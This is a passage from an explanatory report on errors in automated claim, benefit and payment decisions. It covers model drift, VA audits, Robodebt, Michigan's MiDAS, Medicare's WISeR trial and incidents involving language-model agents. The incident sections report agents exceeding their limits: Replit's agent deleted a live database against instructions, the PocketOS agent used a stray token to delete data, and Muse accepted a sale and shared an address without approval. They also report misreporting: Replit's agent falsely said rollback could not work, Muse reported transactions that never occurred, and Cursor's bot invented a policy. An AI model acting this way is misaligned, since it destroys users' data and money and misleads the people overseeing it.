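An agent that makes many requests per claim would have been more exposed to misrouting. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so an agent whose first request was misrouted could get degraded answers at most later steps. The degraded answers would therefore be concentrated in a few claims. The risk also depended on where the insurer bought the service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

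Quality can also fall when the model and its servers are working normally. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One, on March 4, reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to make it faster. Anthropic reversed this on April 7 after users objected. Another, on April 16, added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic withdrew it four days later when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

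The remaining change, on March 26, was a programming error. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn as well, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The error passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and the company fixed it on April 10. A claims agent that waited more than an hour for an adjuster to find a document would have met the condition that triggered the error. An insurer that called the model directly would not have been affected, but one that built its agent with Anthropic's toolkit might have been.

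In both episodes users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it, so complaints are worth monitoring, but they are unreliable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose month after month for more than a year. It rose by 1.71 percentage points a month across more than 1.2 million votes, according to *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The standards of people who use a claims system may change less than those of visitors to a website that shows off new models. Still, a rise in complaints is poor evidence of drift by itself, though it is a good reason to rerun a fixed test set.

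### Predictive models for credit, fraud and claims

A bank that runs its own credit model has no version drift, so any decline before retraining comes from data drift or concept drift. The best-known measurement of such decline is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela and colleagues (2022). They trained four common types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data. In 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset, the model got worse with age. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

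The 91% figure is the share of models that got worse. It doesn't show how much they declined, and a small decline may cost less than retraining. It also combines all causes of decline, although data drift and concept drift need different remedies.

A firm can separate the effect of a change in the mix of cases from the effect of a change in the model's accuracy if it knows the error rate for each type of case before and after. Suppose a credit model gets 4% of decisions wrong for applicants with steady incomes and 12% for those with irregular incomes, who make up a tenth of applicants. The overall error rate is 4.8%. A year later, applicants with irregular incomes make up 30%, and the model gets 20% of their decisions wrong, while the error rate for steady incomes is still 4%. The overall rate is now 8.8%, a rise of 4 percentage points.

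The change in mix alone would have raised the rate by 1.6 points, which is the effect of data drift. The change in the error rate for irregular incomes alone would have raised it by 0.8 points, which is the effect of concept drift. The remaining 1.6 points arose because the model got worse at the same cases that became more common, so assigning the whole rise to either cause is partly arbitrary. The split also depends on the categories, because a shift from taxi drivers to actors within "irregular income" will look like concept drift.

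The pandemic caused both kinds of drift at once. Sudden job losses, for example, brought lenders more applicants with unusual incomes, which is data drift. In a Bank of England survey in 2020, about a third of banks reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. The banks were assessing their own models, and the survey did not measure errors or separate the effects of the two kinds of drift.

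Payment relief also changed the recorded outcomes that credit models predict. The CARES Act, a US law of March 2020, required lenders that granted relief to keep reporting borrowers as up to date if those borrowers had been up to date before. Borrowers with the same income and debts as in 2019 were then less likely to have a recorded default, which is concept drift. Their cleaner credit records also became inputs to other lenders' models, which is data drift. A model could therefore appear to overpredict defaults in 2020 even if no borrower had become better able to pay.

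When lockdowns moved shopping online, fraud models received more online orders, which is data drift. A first online order from an elderly customer also became a weaker sign of fraud, which is concept drift. Drivers of a given age, car and address drove less and so had fewer accidents, which is concept drift for a motor insurer's model unless its inputs include mileage.

A model's errors are harder to measure in live use than on an old dataset. A lender sees whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If the model starts refusing good customers, repayment on its approved loans may still improve. Similarly, an insurer that investigates only the claims its fraud model flags never learns about most of the fraud the model misses.

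### From a measured change to wrong payments

Few studies link a measured change in a model to wrong payments. Outside researchers do not have the claims data, and firms that do rarely publish the results. Even Anthropic's account gives only the number of affected requests, not what the bad answers cost its customers.

An insurer that kept the inputs and decisions of past claims could measure how version drift affects its decisions. It would run 1,000 of those claims through the altered model and compare the new decisions with the stored ones. When the two decisions on a claim match, they are both right or both wrong, so staff need to check only the claims on which they differ.

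Suppose 40 decisions differ, and staff find that the new decision is wrong on 25 claims, the old one on 10, and both on the other 5. The change has added a net 15 errors per 1,000 claims, or 750 a month for an insurer that handles 50,000. This estimate is rough because so few decisions differ, and the true monthly figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 1,330. If every error is a $400 payment that the insurer did not owe, the errors cost between $68,000 and $532,000 a month.

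## Official audits of automated benefit and claim decisions

Government auditors can open claim files and work out what each person should have received, which outside researchers rarely can. They check either every decision or a random sample, so they can estimate an error rate. The most detailed recent example concerns the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which lets software grant some benefits without human involvement.

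### Survivors' benefits at the VA

The VA pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. Its automated system takes data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate and the application, and applies predefined rules. If the claim meets all the conditions, the system grants it, authorises the payment and writes the decision and the letter. Otherwise it passes the claim to staff.

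For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), inspectors checked a random sample of 160 claims that the system had granted between September 2023 and August 2024, then projected the results to all of the roughly 8,100 claims it granted in that period. Only the first column of figures in the table contains actual counts.

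| Fault | Counted in 160 claims | Central projection | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list all the evidence | 160 | 8,119 | at least 8,000 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 | at least 7,900 |
| Letter omits findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 | at least 7,000 |
| Internal summary sheet is in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | about 6,500 |
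| Payment is wrong | 9 | 418 | at least 190 |
| Total of wrong payments | – | $6.7 million | at least $2.7 million |

The $2.7 million that most news reports quote is a lower limit, and the inspectors are 90% confident that the true total is higher. The central projection is more than twice as large but very uncertain, with a range of $1.6 million to $11.8 million. Both figures include overpayments and underpayments, such as when the system sometimes failed to pay the extra amount due to a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver.

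The payment figures rest on very few files. Half the sample consisted of deaths involving hypertension (high blood pressure), because early tests had suggested more errors there. These claims are a small part of the total, so each one in the sample stood for about 12.5 grants, while each of the others stood for about 89. The projection of 418 therefore implies that five of the nine wrong payments were in hypertension claims and four in the rest:

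5 × 12.5 + 4 × 89 ≈ 418

Those four files account for about 85% of the projected number. The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the VA that runs the system, objected that the inspectors had not shown hypertension claims to be more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had never concluded this, and five errors in 80 compared with four in 80 would not be evidence for it.

The audit's best-known figure, 98%, is the share of grants in which the decision or the letter had at least one legal or procedural fault. The evidence supported most of the grants, although WHQR's radio report, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), makes it sound as if almost every survivor got the wrong result. The figure includes faults in decisions, so it isn't the share of defective letters. At least 7,000 letters, or about 86%, omitted the favourable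 findings, which are facts the VA has accepted, such as the claimant's marriage to the veteran. These findings bind the VA in later decisions unless it can show a clear error, so a survivor whose benefit comes under review may need them.

The agency disputes part of this, maintaining that the automated decisions comply with the law. In its view, the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not specify whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. Its own pension staff had agreed with the inspectors' findings in 2025. The missing long explanations breached only the agency's manual, and the VA removed that requirement in March 2025, the month the inspectors first presented their results. Nearly 8,000 of the faults would therefore not count today, even if the letters were unchanged.

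The inspectors sampled only grants, so the audit cannot show how often survivors were wrongly refused, a risk that a lawyer warned of in an interview with WHQR. When the system cannot grant a claim, it passes the claim to staff, so refusals would have to be checked in the staff's decisions.

### The pulmonary hypertension case

*VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (Lostritto, 2026), a law firm's guide for survivors, gives the fullest account of one wrong payment that shows how a rule can fail. The VA had accepted that a veteran's hypertension was connected with military service. The veteran died in 2023 of respiratory failure and chronic lung disease, neither of which was connected with service. The death certificate also listed pulmonary hypertension as a contributing cause. Pulmonary hypertension is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and is a different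 condition from hypertension.

A VA system treated a veteran's pulmonary hypertension as the veteran's service-connected hypertension and granted the claim in two days, according to *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026). The VA needed a medical opinion to connect the two conditions and did not have one. The payments totaled $22,692.

The most likely cause is a rule that searched for the word "hypertension" on the death certificate and in the veteran's record. Such a rule works for most claims but fails whenever the word is part of another disease's name. A current language model would probably have recognised the difference, so replacing rules with a model could prevent some errors of this kind while introducing others.

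The survivor may not have to repay the money. Lostritto explains that the VA cannot create a debt for past payments if the mistake was entirely its own and the recipient had no reason to know of it. The VA can still stop future payments.

### Finding and correcting a rule fault

The pattern of errors points to faulty rules rather than drift or hallucination. All 160 decisions failed to list all the evidence, and most listed only the death certificate. A model that hallucinates usually gets some cases right. Drift would have made the results change over time, but an analyst at the agency had reported the same omission in April 2020, and the inspectors found similar errors when they looked at 20 more decisions from autumn 2025.

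A fault that affects every decision takes very little auditing to find. One person could have found the missing evidence by comparing a single decision with the law. But if a language model invents a fact in 1% of decisions at random, an auditor might have to check a few hundred to see one example. Rule faults that affect only rare cases, such as the confusion over pulmonary hypertension, also take a large sample to find.

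The bigger difference is in correcting the error after it is discovered. Once the VA knows about the confusion, it can search its database for every grant in which the death certificate mentions pulmonary hypertension and the veteran had service-connected hypertension. It can then correct the rule and rerun those claims to confirm that the correction works. If a model had invented the link, there might be no common feature to search for, so staff would have to recheck all the grants. Running the model again might produce the right answer even though nobody had fixed the problem. With concept drift, the VA would also have to work out when the correct answer changed and recheck the decisions made since then.

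The VA has been slow to correct a fault that was easy to find. The pension staff closed the analyst's report in the month they received it because they believed listing the death certificate in the decision and the application in the letter was enough. Later quality checks missed the problem because their checklist covered whether the system had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, which a system with a faulty rule can do every time. The agency's target date for the corrections was October 31, 2026, six and a half years after the report.

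The agency argues that its staff checklists are designed to catch variation between people, which automation does not have. This is a fair reason to check fewer automated decisions, but each check should be more thorough, because the same fault may be present in every decision.

Tracing a fault in the rules also depends on keeping the old versions. In an audit of a calculator that the VA uses for disability compensation, the VA Office of Inspector General (2025) demonstrated faults with hypothetical cases. But the VA had not kept earlier versions of the rules, so nobody could determine when the faults had begun. A firm has much the same problem when a provider replaces a language model and withdraws the old version.

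A separate audit of automated burial claims examined 150 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, the inspectors projected that 83% of about 12,500 claims contained an error and that 16% were underpaid, by $1.9 million in total. The system handled 90% of burial allowances correctly, but it had no adequate rules for the cost of transporting the body. In one case, a surviving spouse ticked "no" for transport costs but attached a receipt for $735 in transport costs. The software did not pay the $735 or refer the claim to staff.

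### Averaged incomes in Michigan and Australia

Two earlier systems did far more damage, and both relied on the false assumption that people earn their income evenly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate their earnings in each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the calculation assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. It therefore produced a debt for benefits the person had been entitled to.

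The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019 and announced refunds in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against the method in 2014, before the scheme began. The software calculated correctly, so no test of the code against its specification would have revealed the problem.

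Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, spread quarterly wages over the weeks of the quarter and treated the resulting discrepancies as signs of fraud. It could also find people guilty of fraud for not answering a questionnaire. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made many of these findings without staff involvement. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed the findings and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that were fully automated and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

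### Medicare's trial of AI review

The systems in these audits ran on explicit rules. A trial in Medicare, the US health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is a closer test of newer technology. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in six states in January 2026. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can request approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Private companies use AI to help review the requests and claims.

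The software can approve a request by itself but cannot refuse one. A clinician must review every refusal, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. A wrong approval may therefore be the software's error alone, but a wrong refusal means that a clinician also made the error or failed to catch it.

The companies have a financial reason to refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets their pay as a share of the spending their refusals avoid, and they lose the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also reduces the pay of companies whose decisions are late or inaccurate. But records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency show that a low quality score costs a company only 5–10% of its payment. If the companies refuse too often, either the incentive or the software could be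 the cause.

KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes refusals that made no sense to doctors. A radiologist in Oklahoma said a request was refused because of numbness, although the radiologist had recorded four times that the patient had none. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in the neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Some doctors suspect hallucination, but the head of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any. Asked about the suspected AI errors, the CMS official in charge said only that the agency appreciated feedback and would use it to help doctors understand the process.

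Nobody has publicly traced any of these errors to a model. A language model can miss the "no" in "no numbness", but so can a hurried clinician or a program that searches for keywords. To trace such an error, an investigator would need the patient's notes, the software's output before the clinician saw it, and the clinician's own record. Comparing them would show whether the numbness first appeared in the software's summary or in the clinician's record. EFF asked CMS for any accuracy or hallucination tests of the companies' software, but the records released so far don't show how the AI systems work.

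The delays are better documented, and most of the known causes have little to do with AI. CMS expects a decision within three days. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days took 15 to 20, according to Senator Cantwell's office. EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS criticised four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company, which had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, accepted full responsibility. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters and blamed technical problems that, it said, had not affected the clinical reviews.

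In Ohio, the reviewing company warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. The company planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Any requests approved this way count as part of the trial, but they can't be used to measure how well AI reviews requests.

The published approval rates do not measure accuracy either. Humata's chief executive told KFF Health News that 88% of cases get an immediate yes, but this covers only cases in which the clinical data support approval, so it doesn't show how often the software approves requests that should be refused. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas about 62% of requests are approved at first and 84% after a doctor's review. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later. That would be alarming if the software had refused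 them, but it may simply have referred doubtful cases to a doctor, as it should.

In the trial's first six months, visits for steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%, according to a medical journal study reported in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether the patients had needed the treatment. An audit could find out by having independent doctors review the files for a random sample of refusals. CMS says that it regularly audits the companies' decisions, but when Think Global Health asked about refusal rates, two companies referred the question to CMS, which did not reply.

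GAO, Congress's auditor, has examined the WISeR trial only on a point of law. It concluded in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the trial took effect. The trial was still running as of late November.

### Whether rules or models do more harm

All the wrong payments measured in these audits came from rule-based systems. This doesn't show that learned models do less harm, because auditors have had far more time to examine the older systems. *Audit of VBA’s Automated Burial Payments*, by the VA Office of Inspector General, resulted from an allegation made in October 2014, more than eleven years before WISeR began. Official audits that give an error rate for payments decided by a learned model are very hard to find. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, some of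 them learned, and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. But it mainly checked how well agencies managed the algorithms, not how many people got the wrong decision.

The audits also don't show that automation is worse than staff. In a VA review from August 2026, inspectors found that staff had mishandled about 34% of 27,100 cases involving reductions in disability pay, according to MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*. These cases differed from the survivors' claims and were probably harder, and some of the errors involved missing notices rather than money. A fair comparison would require staff and software to decide the same claims.

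The VA audit's method would also work for a learned model, because the inspectors compared each decision with the correct one and did not need to know how the system reached it. But a sample large enough to find a rule fault may be too small to find a model's errors. If a language model made a wrong payment in 1% of the survivors' claims at random, it would make about 81 errors a year, far fewer than the projected 418. Inspectors who checked 160 claims would have a one-in-five chance of missing them all. They also could not detect a change of model during the year by checking about 13 claims a month.

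Complaints are also more likely to expose a fault in a rule than a fault in a model. Hundreds of thousands of Australians received debts from the same calculation, so their lawyers could challenge it in a single case. The refusals of the two patients, one over numbness and the other over the wrong part of the spine, have no obvious fault in common, so each would look like an isolated mistake even if a model caused both.

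## Incidents in which language models invented facts, records or payment details

Incident reports exist only because somebody noticed a mistake, unlike audits, where the auditors choose which files to examine. The reports therefore can't give an error rate, but the better ones trace a single mistake from a language model's output to a record or a payment. The audits couldn't do this because they covered rule-based systems.

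### Invented policies

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, stated on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the lower fare on November 17, but staff said the airline would not pay. In February 2023 an employee acknowledged the chatbot's "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

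In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages in this binding order appear to be C$20 too low, an example of people also making unnoticed errors in payments. The two fares in the ruling add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the tribunal also overstated what the outbound flight should have cost by C$10.

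The case may not be an AI hallucination, though it often appears in lists of them. Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, points out that it may not have used AI. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT was released, when many companies' chatbots still gave prewritten answers. If a person wrote the answer Moffatt received, the error was a rule fault, and every passenger who asked the same question got the same wrong advice.

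In a clearer case from April 2025, Cursor, a programming tool, began logging customers out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam" that, as quoted by eWeek, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Sam was a language model, and Cursor had no such policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of customers cancelling their subscriptions as the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News. A co-founder, Michael Truell, then corrected the email on Reddit and apologised. A bug in how the software managed sessions had caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

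As far as the reports show, neither chatbot changed an account or moved any money. The harm arose because customers reasonably believed what they read. The policy Cursor's chatbot invented also helped hide a real fault, because a customer who thinks the logouts are intentional has no reason to report them. An insurer's chatbot could do the same by inventing a waiting period to explain a missing payment.

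### Invented payment details and wrong amounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped run the experiment. Claude could search the web, set prices at the checkout, keep notes on its finances and exchange messages with customers. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claude told them to send money to an account it had made up.

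Anthropic does not say who noticed the error or whether anyone tried to pay. A transfer to an account that doesn't exist should fail, but an invented account name could belong to a stranger. Ordinary code could have prevented this error by inserting the shop's account name, which never changed, into every message. This would not have required better document reading or a cleverer model.

The agent also invented dealings with people. It referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and an employee there pointed out that no such person existed. Later, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had never happened. The false note is more worrying because the agent used its notes to store information that no longer fitted in its working memory. The shop lost money, but mainly for other reasons, such as selling metal cubes for less than they had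 cost.

Similar errors have since affected consumers' own money. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and make bookings. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carried the investigation, Muse reported to some employees transactions that had never occurred. It also made up prices for products they bought, which cost them money. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) adds that one employee ended up paying $888 a month for dog insurance instead of $200. Neither report says whether anyone got the money back.

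Another employee was using Muse for fishing forecasts when it added that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with it. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made up the figures or taken them from another user's account. Meta's spokesperson said that many of the messages employees had flagged as possible mix-ups were hallucinations, which the company had already fixed. Nobody can tell from the message alone whether the balances were leaked or invented, but Meta could investigate by searching its logs for those amounts.

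Infobae reports that, according to a member of the Meta team that builds Muse, the likely cause was that Muse's instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions, and it seemed to hallucinate messages as a result. A model that must send an update when it has no news is in much the same position as one that must fill in a date missing from an invoice.

Muse may also have wrongly reported that a payment had failed. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026) describes how a journalist used Muse to book a hotel in Santa Monica. According to an error message, the card had not been charged, but it had, and Muse had made two reservations for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees. The account is a machine-written summary of an article in The Information, so its details may be inaccurate, and the false message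 might have come from ordinary payment software rather than from Muse. But a false report of failure is especially risky with payments, because a customer or an agent who believes it may pay again.

The largest mistaken transfer among these cases involved Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched in February 2026 with a wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent often sent small gifts to people who asked for help on X, and one of them asked for money to treat an uncle's tetanus, supposedly caught from a lobster. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent tried to send about $300 worth of these tokens but sent all it held, worth about $441,000 at the market price.

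The request may have been dishonest, but it was for a small sum, and Pash attributes the size of the transfer to a software crash. A tool's name exceeded a length limit, and the resulting error ended the agent's session before it could save its recent memory. After the restart, the agent had its long-term notes but no record of the 5% allocation. It bought a few tokens to give away, checked its balance and found about 52 million. It mistook all of them for the new purchase and sent them.

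ChainCatcher reports a competing explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent 52,439,283. This fits the evidence less well, because 52,439 tokens would have been worth $441, not $300, at the price used to calculate the $441,000 figure. A misplaced decimal point is also very unlikely to have produced exactly the agent's whole holding.

The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, so the $441,000 figure overstates what the agent could have sold them for. Nobody reversed the transfer. Edge & Node, a software company, notes that the agent had no hard limit on transaction size. A $500 limit would have stopped the payment, whichever explanation is correct.

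### Misread values in a review of contracts

In March 2025 a programmer, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a tool to help the VA choose contracts to cancel. Lavingia worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk. The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract to a language model, which extracted details such as the total value. The model then classified the contract as "munchable" or not, meaning whether the VA could do without it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts but could not cancel them itself.

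ProPublica obtained the code and the list in 2025 and found that the model had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica describes these values as hallucinated, but its separate analysis of the prompts suggests that many were misreadings. In some cases the model had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were already in public databases, so the VA did not need a model to extract them. Even without those databases, a program that counted repeated values would have found the problem, because a thousand contracts are very unlikely to have the same price.

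Some decisions had even less basis. For one contract, to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the model marked every field "not found" and still classed the contract as munchable. The stated reason was that there was no evidence of "direct clinical support". The tool needed a third option, to abstain, for contracts where the model found no information.

Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA described several rounds of review by its own experts. But staff told ProPublica that in an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia's tool existed, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine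 used in cancer research, but the VA might have chosen the same contracts without it. Someone would have to compare what reviewers saw with the contracts themselves to determine whether the tool caused the cancellations, and the VA has not published those records.

### Agents with more access than the task required

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no changes without approval, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then wrote that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the function anyway and it worked, according to posts quoted by LatestLY.

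The deletion was mainly a failure of permissions, because the only safeguard against the agent changing the live database was an instruction in plain language. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The false statement about rollback was a different and potentially worse error, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such statements.

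A similar deletion in April 2026 affected payments as well. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is an account by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes reservation and billing software for car-rental firms. A programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some login credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also permitted deletions. The deletion erased the live database within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups.

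PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Customers arrived to collect vehicles from car-rental firms that had no record of who they were. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from its database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane spent a day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. This was possible only because those records were separate from the deleted database.

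The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could create tokens with narrower permissions, but Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Its website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API deleted the data at once. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

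Reporters emphasized the explanations that both agents gave afterwards. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The guess is a plausible cause, but a model generates such an explanation when questioned after the event, and the explanation is not a record of what led to the action. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, which was easy to check, so its account of its motives deserves little weight.

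Users can also grant too much access. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, gave Muse "always allow" permission on Facebook Marketplace, expecting it to ask him before accepting an offer. Muse agreed to sell a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. When the buyer arrived that night, Robb was not available, but his account sent an automated message that read "Yep, I'm here!" Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes permission for a task from approval of each action within it, and says that only Meta's logs could show why Muse went ahead. In another case, Muse offered a price $100 below the user's stated minimum, and Meta acknowledged the error.

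### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of these incidents have several causes. The table lists the main cause, meaning the one that, if fixed, would most reliably have prevented the harm. For Lobstar Wilde, for example, the main cause is the missing limit on transactions, because the agent could have misunderstood its balance for many other reasons.

| Case | Main cause | Other causes | Who noticed |
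|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Wrong advice, possibly a rule fault | Customer relied on it | Customer, when staff refused the refund |
| Cursor | Hallucination | Unchecked reply; logout bug | Customers |
| Project Vend's payment account | Hallucination | Model wrote the payment details itself | Not disclosed |
| Muse's invented prices | Hallucination | Users relied on the prices | Meta employees using it |
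| VA contract review | Misread values | Incomplete text; no option to abstain; possibly hurried review | VA staff, according to Lavingia, and later journalists |
| Replit | Missing permission limit | False statement about recovery | User |
| PocketOS | Missing permission limit | Unverified guess; immediate deletion | Founder |
| Lobstar Wilde | Missing transaction limit | Crash; misinterpreted balance | Unclear, as it happened in public |
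| Muse's keyboard sale | Permission too broad | False message that the seller was at home | User |

These incidents suggest different remedies. In the cases with a missing limit, a better model would have made the mistake less likely, but a firm could have prevented the damage without improving the model. In the Cursor case, limiting the bot's access would not have helped, because the bot could do harm just by sending an email.

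None of the cases is clearly due to drift. The Air Canada chatbot's answer would resemble concept drift if it had once been correct, but nothing in the ruling suggests that the policy had changed. The Muse case comes closest to version drift. In late September, a member of the Muse team described a message of unknown origin as a temporary glitch that Meta had resolved the same day, so an update might have caused it. But employees reported similar messages again in November.

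### Why incidents cannot be counted like errors

Drift may be common even though the table lists no cases of it. When an insurer's rate of wrong payments doubles, each affected customer sees a single mistake, and only someone who compares many payments over time can see the increase. A deleted database is much more newsworthy because it is a single event with a date and a victim.

Incident reports also leave out the correct decisions. Reuters found more than two dozen posts about Muse, which had over 10 million downloads. Dividing 24 by 10 million gives about one report for every 400,000 downloads, but the posts came from Meta employees, who are a tiny fraction of users. If 5,000 employees had been using Muse, 24 posts would be about one report for every 200 employees. Neither figure is an error rate, because each person makes many requests and may not notice or report every error. Meta also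 said that employees used different versions of Muse from the public's.

The cases that become public are not typical either. Lemkin, Crane, Pash and Robb all had an audience or a company of their own, and three of the four stories included a striking quotation or a huge sum. Someone whose insurer wrongly refused a claim for an invented reason might have none of these, and might not even suspect an error. Errors that a firm catches before they reach a customer also seldom become news, so the last column of the table misleadingly suggests that customers find errors and firms' own checks do not.

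Details can change as a story spreads. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports the deletion as Lemkin's claim. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, presents the deletion as fact and reports permanent data loss, although Lemkin had already posted that the rollback worked. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage at PocketOS. According to Crane's post, the 30 hours was how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS's clients were by then working from the old backup. Incident counts and loss totals drawn from such databases will include these errors.

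Even the companies involved may be unable to reconstruct what happened. In an example from Fortune (2026), a customer tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction the agent disobeyed.

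## What firms report and what supervisors ask of them

Audits and incident reports describe a few systems in detail. Surveys cover hundreds of firms but rely on what those firms report about their own systems, so they are better evidence of where firms use AI and who supplies it than of how often it goes wrong.

### The UK surveys

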